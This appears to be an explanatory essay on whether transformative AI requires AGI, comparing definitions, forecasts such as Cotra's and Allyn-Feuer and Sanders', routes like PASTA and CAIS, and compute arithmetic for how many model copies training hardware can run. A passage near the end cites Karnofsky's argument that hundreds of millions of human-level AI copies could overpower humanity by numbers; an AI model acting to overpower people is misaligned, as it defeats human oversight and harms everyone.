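# Whether Transformative AI Requires AGI, and How Many Copies of a Model It Would Take

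## What the question asks and how to test for "transformative"

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially every intellectual task a human can, about as well. The first term describes an effect on the world and the second an ability, though people often use them interchangeably. A system with large gaps in its abilities would still be transformative if it remade the economy, and AGI would not be transformative if the economy kept growing much as before.

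Whether transformative AI requires AGI depends partly on how many copies of a model can be run. A developer with one capable system can run thousands or millions of copies of it, and an enormous number of merely decent workers might do what one brilliant worker could not. How many copies would be enough depends on what counts as transformative. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen tests, and fairly ordinary cases can pass one and fail another.

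### Training once, running many times

The AI systems in question are mostly neural networks. A trained network, or model, is a file containing a very long list of numbers (its parameters) and a recipe for multiplying and adding them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train the network, a computer feeds it huge amounts of text or other data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters until the outputs are good.

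Inference means running the finished model file to do work. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the new copy can do whatever the old one could. Human skill can't be copied this way, so the thousandth surgeon takes as long to train as the first. Each running copy handles its own stream of tasks and needs its own share of computer hardware while it works, so the available hardware limits how many copies can run at once.

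Two units matter for that limit. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Engineers count a computer's work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when transformative AI ("TAI") might arrive, explains that a language model produces or processes roughly one token each time a signal passes through the network. In the simplest networks, each parameter does about one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 200 billion FLOP per token. At five tokens a second, close to human reading speed, that comes to a trillion FLOP every second.

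Training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. In 2020 Cotra guessed that a model capable of transforming the world would run on about 10^16 FLOP per second at human speed, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Her median estimates for training it with 2020 methods ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must act during training before anyone can tell whether it did well. At the low end, training would use as much computation as running one copy for about 30 million years. An organisation that could afford the training could presumably afford to run a great many copies afterwards. Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing her report. They were guesses, but the gap between training and running would remain large even if the exact values changed.

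### Defining AI by what it does to the world

The term "transformative AI" spread through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had to decide in the mid-2010s how much of its money to spend on risks from AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) began by asking which developments in history were the most significant and whether AI could compare. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions and defined transformative AI by reference to them.

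Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI by its effect rather than its abilities. The definition leaves open whether a machine has consciousness or emotions, and whether it can do most of what people can do. He imagined, for example, systems that analyse scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and that speed up research enormously while lacking many human abilities. He gave two reasons for including such systems. First, their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, he based his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years on the many possible paths to it, some of which would not require replicating even most of what a human brain does.

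Five years later Cotra described the same motive to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety interview series AXRP. People kept asking about an AI's feelings, or whether it could love, and her colleagues wanted a term that referred only to the impact. She also conceded that the term lacked concreteness.

Her report made the idea somewhat concrete again by narrowing it to a "transformative model" and trying to estimate the computation needed to train one. Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to her report in 2022, explains that the term means a single model such that running many copies of it would change the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. In the interview with Filan, she described one trained model "like GPT-3 or something like that" (OpenAI's 2020 language model), replicated and used everywhere, "general purpose enough, not necessarily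 full blown AGI". This version of the idea makes it possible to count copies, because it involves one trained model, some number of running copies, and a change in the world that either happens or doesn't.

Cotra's reference point for "general purpose enough" was a virtual human, a model that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She told Filan that this seemed "sufficient if not quite necessary". A transformative model might be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable overall, though she doubted that a model far below human level on many dimensions would be enough. This was her judgement, and she didn't claim to have derived it.

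The assumption of a single model was also a convenience. Cotra said that several specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, might together transform the economy before any single model could. Epoch AI also notes that the effects need not come from one model, but argues that the assumption is still a good proxy.

### What each test would have someone measure

Karnofsky knew that "comparable to the industrial revolution" left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system qualifies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

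- It can perform all the functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of an industrial-revolution-sized transition.
- It can perform, without help and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over 50% of total world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

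Only the wages description comes close to something a statistician could check. The statistician would list the tasks people did for pay in 2016, weight each by the wages it earned, and calculate what share AI can now do at a similar price. The science and surveillance descriptions depend on historians agreeing afterwards about what caused what.

The 2016 base year matters. Cotra points out that technology has already automated more than half of the work people did in 1500, most of it farming, and that past waves of automation seem to have had little or no lasting effect on the share of people who can find employment. Automation passed the threshold of half of 1500's tasks long ago, but took centuries to do so. A share-of-work test therefore needs a base year and probably also a speed, and the wages description gives only the base year.

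Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used a similar test in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a survey of attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 that received 164 complete responses. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans for 50% or more of economically useful work. Their questions were about tasks rather than jobs, because a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing any lawyer. They also distinguished narrow systems, which could collectively reach a given share of tasks, from a broadly capable system, a single algorithm that handles a wide variety of tasks. They noted that people who work on AI strategy had not agreed on any threshold for "transformative".

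The survey's median respondent expected an even chance of AI systems collectively being able to do half of human tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Raising the threshold from half of tasks to nearly all of them therefore delays the forecast by 40 years. The median respondent also thought that AI could already feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, when it had plainly not taken over a fifth of the world's work. A test for "transformative" therefore has to specify whether it measures feasibility or actual replacement.

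Ross Gruetzemacher went at the problem from another side with Jess Whittlestone. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four existing definitions, Karnofsky's among them, and found them all somewhat ambiguous. What the cases people call transformative have in common, they argued, is practically irreversible change: change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has. Such change can be broad or narrow, and it can be more or less extreme, which gives them a scale with three levels:

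- "Narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One sign would be a pervasive rise in productivity.
- "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's "transformative" is their "radically transformative", so writers use the same word for events of very different sizes. Luke Muehlhauser complained about this confusion in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019). He wrote that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean the much smaller change that others call a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution had a far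 larger effect on them than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Karnofsky, however, had offered a speed-up of science on the scale of the Scientific Revolution as an example of what might qualify, so even within Open Philanthropy it was not quite settled how large a change the term required.

The growth test has a numerical threshold. Cotra told Filan that her working definition was AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. That works out to growth of about 32% a year instead of 2.8%. Over 25 years, output would grow about 1,000-fold instead of doubling. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* restates the threshold a bit more loosely, as gross world product growing by roughly 20–30% a year.

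### Definitions of AGI wander too

Definitions of AGI also differ on what abilities it requires. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists several definitions. A 1997 paper on international security described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2023, Google DeepMind's researchers proposed five levels, from "Emerging", comparable to unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman". OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

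OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is very nearly the "over 50% of total world wages" in one of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI. With these two definitions, AGI and transformative AI almost coincide, so there is little point in asking whether one requires the other. Other definitions in METR's collection are based on effects, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10% a year. The question is meaningful only if AGI means an ability, so the calculations that follow use the definition at the top, the ability to do essentially every intellectual task about as well as a human.

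### One imagined case

Suppose a company releases a model that can do half of all office work, measured by hours and by wages. It does this work as well as the people who do it now, and more cheaply, but it can't do any physical work. Businesses everywhere run as many copies as they like. Is this model transformative AI?

| Test | What one would check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change as large as the industrial revolution | Historians' judgement | Unclear for decades |
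| Does all the work of scientists in developing a decisive technology | Whether AI developed it without help | Probably not, since most research needs laboratory work |
| Surveillance or weapons that drive the transition | Historians' judgement | Depends on which half of office work |
| Tasks worth over 50% of 2016 world wages | Wage-weighted share of tasks | No |
| Replaces humans in 50% of economically useful work | Share of work replaced | No |
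| Broad, irreversible change on the scale of electricity | Productivity across most sectors | Probably yes |
| Growth ten times faster | World output, year by year | Probably no |
| AGI | Range of intellectual tasks | No |

A system that did half of office work would fail both share-of-work tests. Physical work earns some of the world's wages, so half of office work must be less than half of all work. Office workers' share of the world's wages determines how far short that system would fall, and whether one that did 90% of office work would pass.

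The model frees up less than half of the world's labour. If every displaced worker found something equally valuable to do, and all kinds of work had to expand in step, world output would rise once, to less than double its old level. Even a full doubling, spread over ten years of adoption, would add only about 7% a year and bring total growth to roughly 10%. That would be astonishing by historical standards, but it is a third of what the growth test requires. The extra growth would also stop when adoption was complete, whereas Cotra told Filan that a transformative model dropped into today's world would double the economy within a couple of years and "keep accelerating from there". The estimate would be higher if cheap office work sped up invention, or if the economy could make do with far more office work and proportionately less of everything else.

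An AI could also pass the share-of-work test but fail the growth test. RAND, the American policy research institute, simulated two stylised futures: "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and "Agent World", where it is fully autonomous and can completely replace human workers. Annual GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World. An AI that completely replaces human workers passes every proposed share-of-work test. But a further 3.8 points would leave growth well short of the growth test's threshold, unless assistive AI had already pushed it past roughly 25% a year. If RAND's model is right, there could be AGI, by almost anyone's definition, without transformative AI in Cotra's sense.

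### Whether anyone can forecast with these definitions

One objection is that most of this is too vague to bet on. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, but it's hard to see how two people who disagreed about that claim would settle a bet. He acknowledged that his detailed definition was "far from precise" and that neither of his definitions strictly implied the other. The detailed definition was partly meant to help readers imagine how they would judge for themselves. Later, on his blog Cold Takes, *Forecasting transformative AI* described the term more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". It focused mostly on one kind of system, AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

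A sharper version of the complaint is that the computer age has already outdone the industrial revolution, if we count only how many times output multiplied. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows about ninefold in eighty years, and the world economy grew by much less than that between 1760 and 1840, the usual dates for the industrial revolution. By that measure, someone could seriously claim that ordinary software was transformative decades ago.

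The industrial revolution matters because it changed the growth trend. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite economic historians who treat it as the start of self-sustaining, accelerating growth, a "phase transition" after which the old parameters stopped applying. The computer age has mostly continued the trend that began then. A growth test captures this difference because it compares growth rates and ignores totals. It is also practical, since statisticians already estimate world output every year and the difference between 3% and 30% growth would be obvious.

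Deciding whether AI is transformative still takes some judgement. If growth took off, people could disagree about how much of it to credit to AI. Cotra's definition also covers a model that would speed up growth tenfold if people deployed it widely, so a model that governments banned on its first day could still qualify without affecting growth. Effects can also take time to appear. Muehlhauser suggests that developments had more or less guaranteed the industrial revolution's eventual impact by 1810, long before most of it arrived, and that AI might lock in a transition in the same way.

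The calculations that follow use the growth test in its conditional form: if a given number of copies of a given model were at work, would world output grow by something like 30% a year? This is the only test on the list with a unit, so we can estimate the result by converting copies into workers, workers into output, and output into a growth rate. We have no similar way to get from a number of copies to how historians would judge the change. The exact threshold matters less than it seems to. Epoch AI's guide makes a similar point about Cotra's forecast, which relied on comparisons with the brain and would probably have used the same ones under a somewhat different definition.

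The growth test misses some serious changes, though. A government that used AI to read every message and watch every street might permanently end organised dissent without changing output by even a percentage point. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI available when they wrote might be enough to cause irreversible change of this kind in policing and privacy, and that drone swarms might change warfare as much as nuclear weapons did. The test would also miss a gradual handover to AI. If AI systems came to make most important decisions over a century in which the economy grew by 1% a year, few people would deny that society had been transformed.

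These omissions all favour the conclusion that transformative AI needs something close to AGI, running in very large numbers, because growth of 30% a year is about the hardest of the tests to pass. A system that is too narrow to produce that growth, or that runs in too few copies, could still be transformative in Karnofsky's original sense.

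## Judging whether the system has to be general

People who say that AI must become AGI before it can transform the world often confuse two claims. One is that AGI is sufficient for transformation, meaning that building it would be enough. The other is that AGI is necessary, meaning that nothing less would be enough. Neither claim implies the other. A lit match is sufficient to burn down a dry barn, but it isn't necessary, because lightning could also start the fire. Oxygen is necessary for the fire, but it wouldn't start one by itself.

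A machine with every human intellectual ability could plausibly remake the economy, but that doesn't rule out a machine with two thirds of those abilities doing the same. Refuting the claim that AGI is sufficient requires describing AGI that changes little, perhaps because it costs $10,000 an hour to run or because every government bans it. The claim that AGI is necessary needs a different counterexample, a system that transforms the world while lacking abilities that most people have.

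The order of arrival also matters, because a lesser system that could have been transformative would make little practical difference if AGI came before it or only a few weeks after it.

### Routes that do without AGI

The least demanding route to transformative AI needs a system that is extremely good at a few important things. One of Karnofsky's examples was AI that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science while remaining limited in others. Such a system must make real advances in its field much faster than human scientists do, but it can lack almost every other ability, including the ability to work in a neighbouring science.

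Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, adds that narrow AI might revolutionise the production and distribution of energy and end scarcity, or that a malicious person might use AI to develop a virus that kills nearly everyone. Some kinds of transformation, such as the virus, need little generality because the AI would only have to help with one project. The energy case less clearly meets the growth test. Very cheap energy would help every industry, but builders, nurses and teachers would still do much of their work at the same speed as before.

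PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", comes closer to passing the growth test. Karnofsky defined it in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which could be one system or a collection of systems. He introduced the term partly to avoid the debate about AGI, and wrote that "something narrower" would be plenty to make this the most important century in history.

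PASTA would matter because of a feedback loop in which ideas lead to better and cheaper AI systems, so more of them can run and produce more ideas. Computers already help with research, but Karnofsky argues that the loop doesn't start because people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit.

He also sketched how developers might build it. They could train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, and then train "manager" AIs to allocate the work and "judge" AIs to check papers for errors or original ideas. He thought companies would probably develop AI for many commercial purposes until some set of systems could do everything in research that used to require a person. He didn't expect this to happen in one deliberate project. In his later summary of Cotra's forecast, Karnofsky noted that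 combining customised systems in this way might avoid an extremely expensive training run.

PASTA doesn't need skills that research doesn't use, such as selling houses, comforting patients or arguing in court. But it would still need a wide range of skills, because research involves choosing a problem, learning the background, running experiments, noticing faulty equipment and persuading a factory to make the result. If AI did 90% of this and left the rest to people, people would still be the bottleneck. A system that could learn any science from a textbook could presumably learn accountancy too, so the first PASTA might be AGI, or very close to it, even though the definition doesn't require that.

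In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) described a future in which AI systems together have general ability without any single system needing to be general. He called it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He pointed out that developing new AI systems is itself a set of tasks that AI can increasingly do. An economy with enough automated development could therefore produce a new service whenever it lacked one. Over time the services would cover nearly every task, although each might do only one.

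Translation is one of Drexler's examples of such a service. A translation system might be far better than any human translator and know a great deal about the world, because translating a sentence well often depends on knowing what it is about, but it would still only translate. In CAIS, agents (AI systems that pursue goals by taking a series of actions) are one useful product among many, and they don't drive progress. Drexler's slogan for this, in the 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, is that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI.

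Drexler's AI services must together cover most work, including the work of creating missing services, but no single service needs broad ability or long-term goals. Whether this is a route to transformative AI without AGI depends on what counts as a system. If a large collection of services counts as one system, and it can do essentially every intellectual task, then it is AGI. Drexler's subtitle was "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence". He makes a good case that transformation doesn't require a general agent, but the economy as a whole would still have general ability.

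An article in Communications of the ACM describes a scheme of this sort, a "Big Switch" that sends each task to the right narrow system. It reports that people in the field generally consider this inadequate, because humans routinely integrate several kinds of thinking. Designing a hospital, for example, means weighing medicine, plumbing, law and cost against each other, and a team of specialists who never talk would do it badly. Human organisations use managers and meetings to coordinate their specialists. CAIS would need services that do the same, and those services would have to understand quite a lot about what the other services do.

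The last route is the one Cotra had in mind, in which a single fairly general model with gaps is copied widely. The model could fall somewhat short of her virtual remote worker and still be transformative, though not far short on many dimensions. She told Filan that it wouldn't need to be quite as powerful as a human brain or do quite as many things, so it might run on about a tenth of the brain's computation if engineers designed as well as evolution does. Engineers tend to do about a hundred times worse, so her rough estimate was a model ten times the size of the brain.

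Dropping the requirement for full AGI reduced the training computation in Cotra's forecast by a factor of ten. That is small compared with the range of her estimates, which spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and not nearly enough to change the forecast much. But Cotra didn't measure the reduction, and nobody knows how much less computation it takes to train a model that is bad at some things.

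### What is likely to arrive first

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) argues that large numbers of unimpressive systems will be at work before very capable ones exist. He bases this on the amount of compute that training takes, using simple algebra.

Suppose a model has *p* parameters and processing one token takes *kp* FLOP, where *k* is a small constant. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which balance a model's size against the amount of training data, developers train it on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20*p* tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one in ordinary use, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about 3 × *kp* × 20*p*, or 60*kp*², FLOP.

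If training lasts *N* seconds, the developer needs hardware that performs 60*kp*²/*N* FLOP per second. After training, the same hardware can run the model. At *kp* FLOP per token, it processes 60*p*/*N* tokens per second. This rate rises with *p*, so a developer who trains a bigger model in the same time can process more tokens per second afterwards, even though each token takes more compute.

Finnveden applied this to a model of about 11 trillion parameters, which a quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 could have trained in a year. The same chips could then run it at about 23 million tokens per second. If the world had 100,000 AI researchers (an invented figure), that would be 230 tokens per second for each researcher. If contributions simply added up, the AI would match all the researchers combined once each token was worth 1/230 of a second of a researcher's thought.

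AI would already be doing far more research than people by the time a single token is worth as much as a second of expert thinking. It would have overtaken them earlier, while its thinking was much weaker. Those weaker systems would compensate by reasoning at great length, splitting problems into small pieces for other copies, or generating huge numbers of answers and picking one. A user might see all this as one very clever AI.

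If Finnveden is right, AI will start to change the world before any single model is broadly better than human experts. This undermines the claim that AGI is necessary, but his argument assumes, as he admits in a footnote, that numbers or speed can compensate for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people would dominate research until AI finally "gets it" and overtakes them by a huge margin. Mediocre thinking is most useful where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A thousand mediocre programmers might well find a bug, because they can run the program and see whether it still crashes, but a thousand people who can't follow a proof will not find the error in it by working in parallel.

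Another of Finnveden's doubts was that AI might automate one task at a time, doing each at least as well as a person would, so that mediocre work never mattered much. More recently, a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his post pointed out that models such as OpenAI's o1 can use extra computation to produce better answers as well as more answers. Finnveden replied that a long chain of ordinary thoughts might still fit his description, but he accepted that "many mediocre or specialized AIs" could be a bad summary of that situation.

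Even if the order is right, the gap could be short. Finnveden expected the problems of more capable AI to come soon after those of weaker AI. The mediocre systems would speed up the research that replaces them, and their replacements would arrive before statisticians noticed any change in world growth.

### Setting the bar high

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean that the AI must be at work on a large scale by 2043, and set the maximum cost at $25 an hour, including any necessary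 robot bodies.

They divided the outcome into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
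| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't itself cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances in AI and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100, but their definition of it is strict. It would exclude an AI as intelligent as a human that advises governments and writes well-cited papers, if running it took enormous amounts of computation. It would also exclude robots that can do most manual work but cost more than low-paid workers.

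Their argument works well against the claim that AGI is sufficient, because AGI that is expensive or lacks enough chips could exist for years without doing most of the world's work. It supports the claim that AGI is necessary much less, because the contest set the high bar, and they didn't try to show that a cheaper system with uneven abilities would leave the world much as it was.

The method also has the well-known weakness that multiplying many probabilities gives a low answer almost regardless of the subject. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this and described two errors a forecaster could make. One is to overlook parallel paths to the same outcome. The other is to give a step the probability it has today instead of the probability it would have if all the earlier steps had succeeded. They said they had made neither error, and they had adjusted for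 some connections between steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster and would also face a greater risk of war.

The 16% for running costs lowers the total the most, and it depends on an estimate of the human brain's computation that is far from settled. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second and that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. Cotra's central estimate was 10^15, five or six orders of magnitude lower, which is enough to eliminate the gap. Raising the running-cost probability to 100% brings their total to 2.5%.

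Each step is a forecast for 2043, so none has been refuted yet, but some of the evidence behind the software steps is out of date. The forecasters illustrated the difficulty of inventing the right algorithms with walking, driving, radiology and the simulation of a worm's nervous system, and noted that the driverless-car company Waymo had spent 14 years without reaching human-level performance. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular commercial service in several cities. For the step about learning, they worried that AI would learn slowly wherever it needs step-by-step feedback and can't simply copy demonstrations. But by 2025, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach its o3 model to search the web and use tools while reasoning, as Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe in *AGI is not a milestone*.

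That model still couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training, so the learning step isn't complete. But the step may matter less than its 40% suggests. If a developer can train a skill once and copy it to every running instance, the training can be worthwhile even if it takes longer than a human apprenticeship.

Changing what the system must do affects the estimate more than updating the evidence does. If the three steps on algorithms, learning and running costs had all succeeded, the other seven would give about 10%. For a system that did only remote work, and so needed no robots, the figure would be 17%. If it could also do its job without a massive expansion of chips and power, as a PASTA might, only the possible derailments would remain, and the figure would be 38%. These figures only remove steps from the table, and changing the system would probably change the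 other probabilities too. But they show how much the 0.4% depends on requiring AI to do nearly everything, everywhere, at low cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, object to using AGI as a threshold. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had immediate consequences and left no doubt that it had worked. They argue that AGI would have neither property because no particular level of ability stands out and the effects depend on what people do afterwards. Businesses must develop products, retrain workers and reorganise, and legislators must change laws. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

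They therefore deny that AGI is sufficient for transformative AI. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, they think nobody would have a reason to change their plans. They don't believe AGI is necessary either. Because AI is superhuman in some ways and worse than a toddler in others, they expect people to feel its transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike.

Their best argument for a high bar is that AI will affect some industries far more than others, and the weakest sector will be a bottleneck on long-run growth. They apply the same reasoning to research. They think science isn't limited by how fast it produces new findings, so a large number of easily made discoveries might achieve little. If they're right, this is a serious problem for narrow research systems and for a PASTA that does the thinking but not the testing, manufacturing and persuading.

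The argument from slow adoption is less secure, because AI might be able to install itself and teach people to use it, which electricity couldn't do. Convergence Analysis suggests that "adoption" may be the wrong concept for AI agents, since the pace could depend on the agents' own goals and abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and regulators to keep AI under human supervision, which would slow adoption. They also concede that they could be wrong about AI self-improvement, which they say might happen without AGI or fail to happen with it.

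### Whether existing models are already AGI

It is hard to say whether recent models count as AGI. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI and the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI", as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. Others thought it was a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a more competent version of o3 that could always find the right web page and run any program it needed. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. They thought it would arguably be AGI by some definitions but would probably still fail badly at many real jobs.

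Language models by themselves are at best mediocre at chess, so whether the imagined system can play well depends on whether we count the chess engine it uses as part of the system. We probably should when judging its economic effects, because an employer doesn't care which part of the software did the work, but we shouldn't when comparing models.

Sceptics have often relied on tests that people find easy. The post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, as stark evidence of what models couldn't do. This kind of evidence goes out of date as models improve. Early language models solved almost none of the puzzles in the first set, but later models solved most of them.

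A perfect score on ARC-AGI puzzles wouldn't prove that a system is general. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Another proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is that an AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. A system could solve every ARC-AGI puzzle, fail to meet either of these standards, and still do the work of a very large number of office staff.

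The AGI label has become less useful even for contracts, which need terms that both sides can agree on. In *Why there is no AGI*, from a personal newsletter, natlikethat says that Microsoft and OpenAI have replaced a clause that depended on OpenAI's board declaring AGI with a fixed date in 2032.

### A checklist for a given system

Transformation probably doesn't require full AGI, and bare AGI isn't enough to produce it. A system that falls short of AGI can still pass the growth test, but only if its gaps don't hold back the rest of the economy. It is therefore more useful to examine the particular gaps than to argue about whether the system counts as AGI. For example, a model might be able to do all the desk work in drug development but have no way to test a drug on people.

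1. **Which tasks can it complete without a person, at a price someone would pay?** The answer should be a list of tasks from real jobs, since a benchmark score leaves out most of what makes a job difficult. The imagined model can read the literature, propose molecules, plan trials and write the application for approval. If a chemist must check every molecule, proposing molecules doesn't belong on the list.
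2. **Which tasks can it not do, and why?** Some gaps come from missing ability and may close with the next model. Others come from cost, from the lack of a body or from law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of large medical experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't let AI carry out however capable it becomes. A better model wouldn't close that gap.
3. **Do other tasks depend on the missing ones?** An AI that can't tell jokes leaves drug development unaffected. An AI that can't run trials leaves every drug waiting for one, so a hundredfold increase in promising molecules mostly produces a longer queue.
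4. **Can anything else fill the gap quickly enough?** People might do it, or a specialised service of the kind Drexler described. Hospitals could run more trials if the model took over their paperwork, but they would still need patients, and the patients would still need time to get better or not. In software there is often no such wait, so a model with an equally long list of failings might transform programming and barely change medicine.

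## Counting how many copies the hardware can run

A system whose capability gaps do little harm will still change very little if its owner can run only a few hundred copies. The count naturally starts with the chips that trained the model, because the developer already has access to them and can use them to run copies when training ends. The basic estimate takes three lines of algebra, but the corrections are harder, and a few of them can change the answer by a factor of a hundred.

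### From a training run to a number of copies

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rough rules that training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP, and that producing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N* FLOP.

1. If training lasts *T* seconds, the chips perform 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second.
2. At 2*N* FLOP per token, the same chips can afterwards produce 3*D*/*T* tokens per second.
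3. If each copy writes *s* tokens per second, the chips can run 3*D*/(*sT*) copies.

The size of the model, *N*, cancels out because doubling the number of parameters doubles both the computation needed to run the model and the number of chips needed to train it on the same data in the same time. Training amounts to running a huge number of copies in parallel, each reading a different piece of text, so the developer must have enough hardware to run many copies before it can put the first one to work.

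The amount of data, *D*, doesn't cancel. Training on more data takes more chips to finish on time, but the finished model needs no more compute to run. Developers can also use extra data to make a smaller model as good as a larger one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a developer could cut the compute needed to run a model about fivefold, without making it worse, by using about 16 times as much compute for training. The training cluster would be 16 times larger and each copy would need a fifth of the hardware, so the cluster could run about 80 times as many copies.

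Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 10 million seconds, which is almost four months. The same chips can then produce 4.5 million tokens per second. That is enough to run 450,000 copies at 10 tokens (about seven and a half words) per second each, or 90,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

Starting from the size of the training run gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 10 million seconds and follows the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Suppose also that running the model takes 1.5 FLOP per parameter per token, and that training takes 50% more compute because some tasks take longer to judge. The model then has 471 billion parameters, and its training chips can process 4.24 million tokens per second, enough for 424,000 parallel tasks. The two results are close because the training data is 9.4 trillion tokens,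 which the 50% increase in compute makes equivalent to about 14 trillion.

Under the Chinchilla ratio, a training run 100 times larger uses 10 times as much data, so its hardware can run 10 times as many copies. The hardware for a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run could handle about 4 million tasks in parallel, and the hardware for a 3 × 10^29 FLOP run could handle about 42 million.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

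Karnofsky gave a much larger estimate in his 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, writing that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to create it to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He was arguing that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by numbers alone, and he noted that this many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

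His calculation, in a footnote, uses 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The table compares this with the worked example, in which a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens implies a model with 333 billion parameters.

| | Worked example | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
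| Computation for training | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Computation for one copy | 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second | 10^14 FLOP per second |
| Running time for the same computation as training | 4.5 × 10^12 seconds | 10^16 seconds |
| Copies it could run for a year | 143,000 | 317 million |

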